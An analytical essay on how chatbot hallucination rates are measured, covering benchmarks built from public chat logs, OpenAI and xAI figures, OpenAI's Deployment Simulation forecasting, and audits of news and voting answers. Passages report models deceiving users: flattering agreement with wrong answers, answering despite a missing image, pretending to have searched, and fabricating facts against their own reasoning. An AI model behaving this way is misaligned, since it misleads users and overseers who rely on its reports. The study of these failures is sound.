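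Alpaca's hallucination rate on the finished set is 99.2%, but this only reflects how the researchers chose the questions. GPT-4-Turbo had the lowest rate, 18.6%, followed by GPT-3.5-Turbo with 35.5%, and the other open models ranged from 52% to 62%. Each type of question makes up a fifth of the set, so these averages don't reflect how common each type is among real users. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 33% on complex reasoning and 9% on requests involving images or sound, so a different mix would have changed its average considerably.

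The study also counts nonsensical and unverifiable answers as hallucinations, along with false ones. One of its five types of question consists of requests that might lead to offensive content, and one listed example of a hallucinated response is a joke about women that the user had asked for. GPT-4 judged the answers by comparing them with reference answers it had written using web search. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that questions chosen to induce hallucinations may not represent everyday use.

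The last step in building FactBench likewise selected for errors. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues split each original answer in the log into separate claims and used a language model with Google Search to label each one supported, unsupported or undecidable. They then gave the answer a hallucination score:

$$H = \frac{U + 0.5\,D}{\sqrt{V}}$$

Here $U$ is the number of unsupported claims, $D$ the number of undecidable claims and $V$ the total number of checkable claims. The square root makes the score depend on length. An answer with 25 checkable claims, of which 3 are unsupported and 4 undecidable, scores (3 + 2)/5 = 1. An answer four times as long with the same proportions scores (12 + 8)/10 = 2. Selecting the highest scores therefore favours prompts that call for long, detailed answers, and travel itineraries are the largest topic in the finished set, at 8.9%.

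The researchers made this selection separately for three tiers of prompts, grouped by the strength of the model that had originally answered them. The hard tier contains prompts that strong models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 had answered badly, and the easy tier contains those that weaker models such as Vicuna-13B had answered badly. Prompts that are hard for a weak model can be fairly easy for a strong one. When the researchers tested newer models, 91.6% of GPT-4o's claims on the easy tier had support, compared with 75.7% on the hard tier.

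The remaining 24.3% of GPT-4o's claims on the hard tier include undecidable claims as well as wrong ones. Two annotators reviewed a sample of undecidable claims and judged 68% of GPT-4o's to be true. The share of supported claims also depends heavily on the checking method. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues scored the same model on the same hard prompts with four methods, and the share ranged from 57% to 87%. That range is wider than the gap between the hard and easy tiers under any one method.

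### Real names in an artificial question

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, took only names from WildChat. They had language models extract proper nouns, such as the names of people, companies, places and software, from its English messages and drop any with several meanings. This left 7,917 names for which they could find usable web pages. About 52% had no Wikipedia page among those sources, so tests based on Wikipedia would miss them. The researchers then asked 15 models to say in a paragraph what they knew about each subject, and checked the claims against the web pages.

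Between 75.1% and 93.4% of claims had support, depending on the model, which implies error rates per claim of roughly 7% to 25%. Error rates per response were far higher. On the 5,891 names for which all five leading models gave an answer, 4.9% of GPT-4o's claims lacked support, but 60.3% of its answers contained at least one such claim. When the researchers reviewed the rejected claims about 50 of the names by hand, they found that 19% of GPT-4o's and 27% of those from Llama-3-70B, an open model, were correct. They didn't check for errors that the method had missed, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the reported ones.

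Abstention affected the ranking here too. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported claims overall, but it abstained on 27% of the names. On the names that all five leading models covered, GPT-4o had the higher share, 95.1% to Claude 3 Haiku's 93.7%.

The study is more useful for comparing subjects than for estimating an overall rate. Of the five largest categories, people had the worst results for 13 of the 15 models. In a separate comparison, all eight models gave fewer fully correct answers about subjects without a Wikipedia page. Neither result shows how often a user encounters an error, because a name that one person mentioned counts as much as a name that thousands mentioned. Many users who typed a name may also have wanted something other than facts, such as a story set in the place they named. The study also excluded names without usable web pages, and these were probably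 the most obscure subjects.

### Grading the answers users received

AuthenHallu comes closest to measuring how often models hallucinate in typical use. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) graded original answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M without selecting for difficulty. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, and removed those with redacted names, unsafe content or unusually short or long questions, which left about 48,000. They then dropped topics dominated by writing stories or code, where errors are hard to judge objectively, leaving about 25,600 conversations on 24 topics. They chose 400 of these, drawing on each topic in proportion to its size and taking the conversations closest to its centre.

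People found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 conversations. The definition again covers more than false statements of fact. Of the 251 answers, 85 conflicted with the request, as when a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described what amphetamines are. Another 9 contradicted themselves or the earlier conversation. The remaining 157 conflicted with known facts, so the rate for factual errors alone was 19.6%.

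The two answers in a conversation tended to be right or wrong together. Both contained a hallucination in 88 conversations, about twice as many as chance would produce. The correlation is about 0.56, so by the formula for grouped questions the 800 answers carry about as much information as 510 independent ones. This gives a 95% interval of about 4 percentage points either side of 31.4%. That interval understates the uncertainty, because Ren and colleagues picked the most central conversations rather than a random sample, and a single person labelled half of the set. On the half that three people labelled, agreement was only moderate, at 0.59, compared with 0.81 for HaluEval's labellers on the same scale.

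The rates by topic vary widely:

| Topic | Rate | Topic | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and numbers | 60% | Science and environment | 33% |
| Dates and times | 60% | Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42% | Finance and investment | 28% |
| Chatbots and online AI tools | 42% | Data and business technology | 26% |
| Nature and simple concepts | 41% | Games and media | 22% |
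| Grammar and language correction | 40% | Life advice | 20% |
| AI assistants and prompt design | 37% | Cooking and dangerous content | 18% |
| Medicine and health | 36% | Professional emails | 17% |
| Languages and translation | 33% | Casual conversation | 14% |

The other six topics, which include jokes, greetings and definitions, had no hallucinations. Topics averaged 17 conversations each, so a rate of 60% has a margin of error of more than 20 points, and only the broad pattern is reliable. The topics also reflect who visited the site. Three of the seven with the highest rates concern AI, which hobbyists and researchers probably raise more often than other people do.

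The headline rate of 31.4% mostly reflects small, old open models. Vicuna-13B gave 45.75% of the answers, and Koala and Alpaca gave another 17%, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 1.25% each. The rate is therefore an estimate for visitors to one website in mid-2023 who asked certain kinds of question, and it doesn't show how often current chatbots hallucinate. It also leaves out story and code answers. If those had contained no hallucinations, the rate over all 48,000 conversations would have been about 17%.

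Placed side by side, the five tests have little in common beyond their subject:

| Study | How it chose questions | Answers it graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Machine-written; least consistent answers | New, from ChatGPT | 19.5% of answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | ShareGPT; Alpaca failed | New, from nine models | 19% to 99% of answers |
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M; worst logged answers | New, from seven models | 24% of GPT-4o's claims unsupported or undecidable, hard tier |
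| Zhao, Goyal and colleagues | Names from WildChat in a fixed question | New, from 15 models | 7% to 25% of claims |
| Ren and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M; central to each topic | Logged, from 25 models | 31.4% of answers |

Only the last row estimates the hallucination rate in typical use, and that estimate applies only to the users and models in that log. HaluEval-Wild and FactBench are deliberately hard tests that use wording from real users.

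### Old conversations and current models

Zheng and colleagues' solution to the problem of old models is to keep the prompts and generate new answers. This works well for the first message of a conversation, but later messages are harder to reuse because they respond to what the old model wrote. A user who writes "no, the second one" is referring to a list that a new model may never produce. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one exchange, so testing only opening messages leaves out much of ordinary use, including any errors that build up over a conversation. Grading the logged answers keeps the conversation intact, but the results then apply only to the old model.

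Even with new answers, the questions may not reflect what people ask now, because chatbots have gained web search and the ability to handle images since 2023. Two of HaluEval-Wild's five question types, or 200 of its 500 questions, ask for things that a text-only model without web access could not provide, such as current information or pictures. A model that could provide them would face a different task, and its correct replies could be counted as hallucinations when judged against the reference answers from 2024. FactBench has the opposite problem, since its filter removed requests for real-time information, which people can now reasonably make of a chatbot with web search.

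Zhao, Goyal and colleagues tested four models from 2024 with web search, which helped three of them a little and made the fourth worse. Web access helped the newer gpt-5-thinking much more, so an offline test probably overstates how many errors users of a current chatbot with search will see.

More recent logs have their own problems. WildChat-4.8M extends the original collection to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how chatbot use changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations and IP addresses late in that period. Much of this activity did not look like conversation, and the study used only data from before September 2024. Other work from 2026, including *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, which examines how users settle into habits, still uses the original WildChat.

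Reweighting by topic can only partly correct for unrepresentative users, since hobbyists and patients may ask different questions about health. Comparing results from a public log with results from private traffic, as OpenAI has done with WildChat, can show how much this matters.

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used a sampling method that would suit a typical-use test better than most of the methods above. From 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, it excluded immediate refusals and conversations labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then drew 100,000 at random from the rest. Leaving out refusals would raise a hallucination rate slightly, since a refusal usually contains no false claim. Otherwise, random sampling roughly preserves how often each kind of question appears. Running the opening messages from such a sample through a current model with web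 search on would give outsiders a more useful estimate than any of the five tests, but only for the kind of people who used WildChat.

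## Developers' measurements on their own users' conversations

A company that runs a chatbot can sample its own users' conversations instead of relying on public logs. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 in August 2025 and found errors in 4.5% of the claims in its responses to production prompts. Since then it has moved towards harder prompts. By September 2026, the factuality test in its newest system card used only conversations in which users had reported an earlier model's mistakes.

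### xAI's information-seeking queries

In November 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, reported a hallucination rate of 4.22% for Grok 4.1, down from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast. The launch announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), describes the prompts as a stratified sample of real information-seeking queries from the company's traffic. Both models could search the web and ran in non-reasoning mode, answering without working through the problem first. xAI calculated the percentage of claims in each response that had a major or minor error, then averaged these percentages, so short and long responses count equally.

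xAI's 4.22% and OpenAI's 4.5% were measured on different kinds of prompts. OpenAI described its prompts as resembling ChatGPT conversations in general, while xAI used only requests for information. To convert xAI's figure into a rate for all Grok use, one would need to know what share of Grok's responses answer such requests. If the share were a quarter and the other responses contained no errors, the overall rate would be about 1.1%.

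xAI also doesn't explain how it divided the queries into strata, or whether it weighted each stratum by its share of traffic. If it took equal numbers of common and rare kinds of query and left them unweighted, the 4.22% describes an artificial mix. The fall of 65% is less sensitive to this, since both models presumably answered the same queries. But xAI had aimed part of Grok 4.1's training at factual errors on information-seeking prompts, so it measured the improvement where one would expect it to be largest.

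xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the accompanying safety document, has no hallucination rate. It does include a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. In non-reasoning mode, Grok 4.1 went along with the user 23% of the time, compared with 7% for Grok 4. Telling someone that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen is a hallucination too. The two comparisons use different older models, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4, so they don't prove that one rate fell while the other rose. Still, nobody should assume that the improvement on ordinary queries extends to questions with a mistake built into them.

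### How OpenAI's prompt sets changed

| Date | Model | Conversations in the factuality test | What counts against a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Resembling production traffic | At least one major error |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Resembling production traffic | At least one major error |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Factuality-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | At least one error of any size |
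| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 (update) | The same three sets | At least one error of any size |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | User-flagged only | Any error; repeating the flagged error |

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, still describes its prompts as "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations". As with GPT-5, OpenAI used a grading model with web access to check for wrong claims. It also used a classifier to pick out the prompts on five subjects: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and news. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% on each subject.

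OpenAI presented the overall rates in charts, and news sites quoted quite different numbers from them. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of responses. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post citing the news site Mashable, reports an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, and a lower rate when the model can browse the web. The 10.9% is probably the share of responses with a major error when the model has no web access.

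The improvement over GPT-5.1 Thinking is 47% measured by claims, 34% by responses and 14% by the figure Mashable used. *Introducing GPT-5.2*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports a 30% fall in responses with errors. OpenAI's system card describes the model only as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

Aigazine's figures for the older GPT-5 Thinking are 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses for gpt-5-thinking, nominally the same model. The rate per claim had fallen by about three quarters, while the rate per response had risen by about half. OpenAI retests the latest version of each older model, so the model may have changed slightly, but different prompts or a different grader seem a likelier cause. Either way, readers can't track progress by comparing figures from different cards, even when OpenAI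 describes both sets of prompts as representative.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) has no section on hallucinations, but OpenAI published relative improvements elsewhere for two new kinds of prompt. eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* reports that hallucinations fell by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, they fell by 22.5% with web access and 9.6% without it.

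In May both kinds of prompt entered the system card itself, alongside a third. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the three sets as follows:

- **Factuality-heavy:** prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. This is the main set.
- **User-flagged failures:** conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which users of earlier models reported a factual error.
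- **High-stakes:** difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

OpenAI warns that "the values below do not reflect production prevalence" for any of the three sets, including the factuality-heavy one, which comes closest to ordinary use. The new high-stakes set contains only difficult prompts, whereas for GPT-5.2 OpenAI took legal and financial prompts without selecting for difficulty and found rates below 1%.

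OpenAI says it uses difficult prompts because they give a more sensitive signal for research. The same proportional drop in errors does take fewer prompts to detect when errors are common. For an 80% chance of detecting a one-third drop, a tester needs about 3,800 prompts per model if the error rate falls from 3% to 2%, but fewer than 300 if it falls from 30% to 20%. A developer comparing versions every week therefore has good reason to prefer difficult prompts, even though they don't show how often users will encounter errors.

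OpenAI reports improvements on these sets as relative reductions. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that August's update, compares two new models with GPT-5.5 Instant. The larger, GPT-5.6 Sol, made roughly 60% fewer errors on all three sets. The smaller, GPT-5.6 Luna, made over 60% fewer on high-stakes prompts but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets. Quoting only the high-stakes result would therefore make Luna's improvement look about twice as large as quoting either of the others. All three sets are hard, so its improvement in ordinary use could differ from both figures.

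### Ordinary traffic and hard prompts side by side

The GPT-5.2 card also directly compares real traffic with difficult tests, though for deception rather than factual error. OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, which includes inventing facts or citations and sounding more confident than the reasoning justifies. For the production figure, OpenAI used automated monitors to check the model's reasoning in large samples of traffic from pre-release trials.

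| Prompts | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Production prompts chosen to provoke deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Search tool broken | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Image missing, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Image missing, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |

In the missing-image tests, OpenAI removed the charts from questions about scientific charts and checked whether the model answered anyway. GPT-5.2 answered far more often than GPT-5.1, especially when the prompt required a fixed format, such as a single integer, that left no room to point out the missing image. In production traffic, however, GPT-5.2's deception rate was almost 80% lower than GPT-5.1's.

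Most users encountered less deception after the update. But a business that automatically sends the model thousands of charts and asks for a number from each might have been worse off if some uploads failed, because its prompts are much more like those in the last row of the table than those in the first.

### What flagged conversations can show

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) keeps only the user-flagged conversations. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use, and writes that these rates "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production".

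It does not say how much higher. For disallowed content, however, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published both kinds of rate for the same model. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in 21% of its replies to prompts selected because earlier models had failed on them, and in 0.063% of its replies in real use, about 330 times less often. The ratio was about 60 for sexual content and about 1,200 for graphic violence. For extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed on every selected prompt but still failed occasionally in real use.

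The ratio for factual errors must be much smaller because factual errors are common. If a model errs in 5% of ordinary responses, its error rate on flagged conversations can be at most 20 times as high. Because the ratios vary so much, there is no standard factor for converting a flagged rate into a typical one.

Flagging also depends on the user noticing the error. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction because they don't know the answer will struggle to recognize a wrong one. Flagged conversations therefore probably contain many mistakes about things users already knew, such as their own profession or home town, and few of the mistakes that users believed, which are likely to do more damage. Some flags will also be wrong, because users can misremember facts.

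Testing on flagged prompts also biases comparisons in favour of a new model over the one that users flagged. Suppose an old model and a new one each always fail on 100 out of 10,000 prompts, an error rate of 1%, with 50 failures in common. If users flag all of the old model's failures and the developer tests both models on those 100 prompts, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on 50. The new model appears to have halved the error rate, though it is no better overall. The test leaves out the 50 prompts on which only the new model fails, because users haven't had a chance to flag them yet.

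How much this affects Astra depends on which models made the mistakes in the set. OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and says only that the flags came from users of "prior models". The comparison is biased in Astra's favour if many of the flagged mistakes were Sol's, but fairer if most came from models older than both, because Sol then benefits from the selection too.

For these conversations, OpenAI reports both whether the new response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the specific error the user flagged. The second metric should be easier to grade reliably, because the grader only has to look for one known error instead of checking every claim against the web. But a response can pass it and still be wrong. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. If a user had flagged the first, 3 July, a later model that answered 15 June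 would not have repeated the flagged error, but it would still have hallucinated. A large fall in repeated errors is therefore impressive only if the share of responses with any error also falls.

According to OpenAI, Astra makes substantially fewer errors than Sol and is significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. The improvement was largest at the settings where the model answers fastest and reasons least.

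### The changing figure for Astra

OpenAI also put a hallucination rate for Astra in its launch post, and then changed it twice. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post. On the afternoon of 3 September, the rate was 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. By 5:20 p.m. Eastern time, the figures had changed to 2% and 9.4%. When Forlini's article appeared the following evening, the post was back to the original figures. Astra's rate was about 66% lower than Sol's with the original figures and about 79% lower with the temporary ones.

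An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made corrections so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of the performance available to users. Such variation is a reasonable explanation for small changes in a score of 80%, but a few percentage points is about as large as a score of 4.2%.

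Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the system card provides "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. OpenAI's quoted reply addresses the changed numbers but not the missing details.

The precision of the measured rate depends heavily on the number of conversations. With 1,000 conversations, a measured rate of 4.2% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, so a drop to 2% on a fresh sample would be surprising. With 200, the margin is about 2.8 points, and the two figures could easily differ by chance. Fortune's article also leaves open which metric the 4.2% refers to. If it is the share of flagged conversations in which Astra makes any error, then Astra is very accurate even on prompts chosen for their difficulty, and its error rate in ordinary use is probably lower still. If it is the share in which Astra repeats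 the old mistake, it is little evidence of how often Astra makes new ones.

### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI does have a method for estimating how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues published it in June 2026 under the name Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
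2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

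Deployment Simulation replaces only one reply and keeps the old model's earlier ones, so the user's latest message still makes sense. It therefore can't show errors that would build up over several of the new model's own replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies in a row did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, use through other companies' software, temporary chats, and any conversation with an attached file. The last exclusion would matter for measuring hallucinations, since people often upload documents and ask questions about them.

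Replaying real conversations has another advantage over written tests, because models can often tell when someone is testing them and may behave differently. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional benchmarks, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main comparison was with what OpenAI calls challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. They resemble the user-flagged set in design. For three model releases, each method predicted whether the rate of each of nine kinds of disallowed content would go up or down. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and the challenging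 prompts in 16.

The simulation's lead of 12 to 7 comes from only five cases. In three of them, all concerning extremism, neither the old nor the new model had failed on any of the selected challenging prompts, and Williams and colleagues counted the tie as a miss. This is a fair criticism of the challenging prompts, because a test on which every model scores perfectly is a poor guide to change, but it is a different failing from predicting the wrong direction. Nine of the 13 cases come from releases that the researchers studied after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results.

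The forecast rates were usually close to the true ones. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, off by a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Differences between the simulated and live environments caused most of the largest errors, and changes in what users asked mattered less. This is encouraging for OpenAI because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't know future questions in advance.

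However, a much simpler method did almost as well. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Its advantage appeared in categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was closer in 8 of 11.

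Williams and colleagues found that the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this variation. A hallucination rate measured on one week's traffic could likewise differ from the real rate in other weeks, even under the same model.

### Whether the method covers hallucinations

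The study's 20 behaviours did not include ordinary factual error. The nearest category, "fabricated facts", covers replies that present something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it is not. It excludes a wrong date, for example, if nothing in the reasoning indicates that the date is wrong. Another category covers replies that present uncertain information as certain, which overlaps with hallucination but also includes statements that turn out to be correct.

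Williams and colleagues' simulation predicted 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 322. The previous model's rate, 268, would have been a better forecast, and by the study's scoring rule the simulation trailed that alternative by more in this category than in any other. The simulation was more accurate for concealed uncertainty, predicting a rate of 339 when the actual rate was 247, but the previous model's rate of 244 was again closer.

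These results don't rule out using Deployment Simulation for factual errors. OpenAI describes it as a general technique that could forecast any property of a model in use, and measuring common behaviours takes far fewer conversations than measuring rare ones. If 5% of responses contain a major error, a random sample of 2,000 would measure the rate to within about one percentage point. Grading would be the hard part. A grader can recognise harassment by reading the reply, but to find a factual error it has to check claims against the web. OpenAI's factuality grader for GPT-5 agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims.

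OpenAI says that in its experiments, the method stops working for errors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one error on average, and none about 37% of the time.

### The WildChat test

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether WildChat, the public log from 2023 and 2024, could replace them. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the researchers also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

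This result is surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two to three years old and came from volunteers on a site popular with programmers. It suggests that a random sample of old prompts can still give a rough idea of current rates. But a factor of 2.44 is a large error for a hallucination rate. If the true rate were 5%, an error of that size would give an estimate of either 2% or 12%, and most of the differences between models that developers advertise fall within that range.

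Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models, adding o3 and GPT-5. They found that 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat gave the worst estimates for six categories that they associated with agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with tools, and these categories accounted for much of the error. They included fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, the two behaviours closest to hallucination. Error rates on questions that a model answers from memory may be easier to forecast, since those questions don't depend on tools that WildChat's users lacked, but nobody has shown this for factual errors.

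WildChat's conversations are also simpler than much current use. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. A model has little chance to say something false in reply to a greeting, so including these greeting-only conversations slightly lowers the measured hallucination rate.

A public log is useful mainly because anyone can run any company's model on it. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned replies, without giving it a list of what to look for. The ranking hardly changed when they repeated the grading with o3, but both graders are OpenAI models and may judge other OpenAI models leniently. The same design with a fact-checking grader would compare hallucination rates across companies on identical, ordinary prompts. No developer can make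 that comparison from private traffic, because the companies can't share their users' conversations with one another.

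## Audits of live chatbots by outsiders

Outsiders can compare companies' chatbots without access to private traffic, by asking them all the same questions. Journalists, fact-checkers and nonprofits have run many such audits with questions they chose themselves, mostly about news and elections.

### News questions from broadcasters' audiences

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The organisers picked 30 core questions from ones that audiences had really asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found a significant issue in 45% of them.

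The 45% figure includes problems other than hallucination. The most common was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, and an answer that cited no source could fail on this even if every statement was true. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, which is closer to a hallucination rate, although it includes misquotations. Gemini's overall figure was 76%, about twice that of any other chatbot, mainly because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems.

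The wording of the questions may have added to the sourcing problems. Each question began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible" (DW is a German broadcaster). Few ordinary users would write this, and it gave the chatbots another chance to misattribute something.

The choice of questions had a large effect too. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The six questions with the highest rates averaged 44% and the six with the lowest averaged 15%, although the chatbots and graders were the same. Each question's rate is fairly precise because it is based on about 90 answers, but 30 questions are a small sample of what people ask about the news.

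The study was a follow-up to one the BBC had published that February. In the BBC's part of the data, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Refusals also fell, from 3% of questions in the first round to 0.5% across all the broadcasters in the second, so more frequent refusals don't explain the improvement. But the organisers had also adapted the questions for an international audience, which may explain part of it.

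### The same questions every day

The broadcasters collected one answer per question from each chatbot in each set. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff chose questions ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

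The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a chatbot clearly gave inconsistent answers, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

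A chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next because its output is partly random, because a web search finds different pages, or because the company has updated the product. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while 70 daily tests can be expected to show about 14 wrong answers. Daily repetition is therefore a good way to find unstable answers. It does little to improve an estimate of the overall hallucination rate, because asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks can produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot but still covers only 22 questions.

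In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after publishing its fact checks of them. Several chatbots gave misinformation both times, so a published correction was not always enough to prevent it.

### Four tests of voting information

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, several groups tested what chatbots told voters. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, and Gardner (2026) summarise one such test in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit had commissioned it from the consultancy Dewey Square Group. The researchers copied common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and applied them to 63 competitive races. They collected 151,872 answers from seven products, including two kinds of Google search result. In an October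 sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics, such as deadlines and registration, were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If all seven chatbots gave the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Most people use only one or two chatbots, so the average over all seven is a poor estimate of any particular voter's risk.

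The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, ran a smaller test in June, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). The researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, with advice from election officials. Of 900 answers in English, 12% were outdated or inaccurate and another 16% left out something a voter needed. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, and they warn that the results don't estimate performance nationwide.

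A third test, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, covered only ChatGPT and Google's AI. On routine questions about registration, dates and voting by mail, it found error rates of 8.2% and 6.9% in late 2025, and no verifiable errors from either in early 2026. Many answers were still incomplete.

Schaul and Duncan (2026) set a harder task in the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. They asked six chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not name the address's congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one.

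| Test | Task | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Autocomplete questions on voting logistics | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voter questions in ten higher-risk states, in English | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
| States United Democracy Center | Routine questions, two products, early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
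| Schaul and Duncan | Voter guide for a given address | Wrong district, where the guide named one | 22% |

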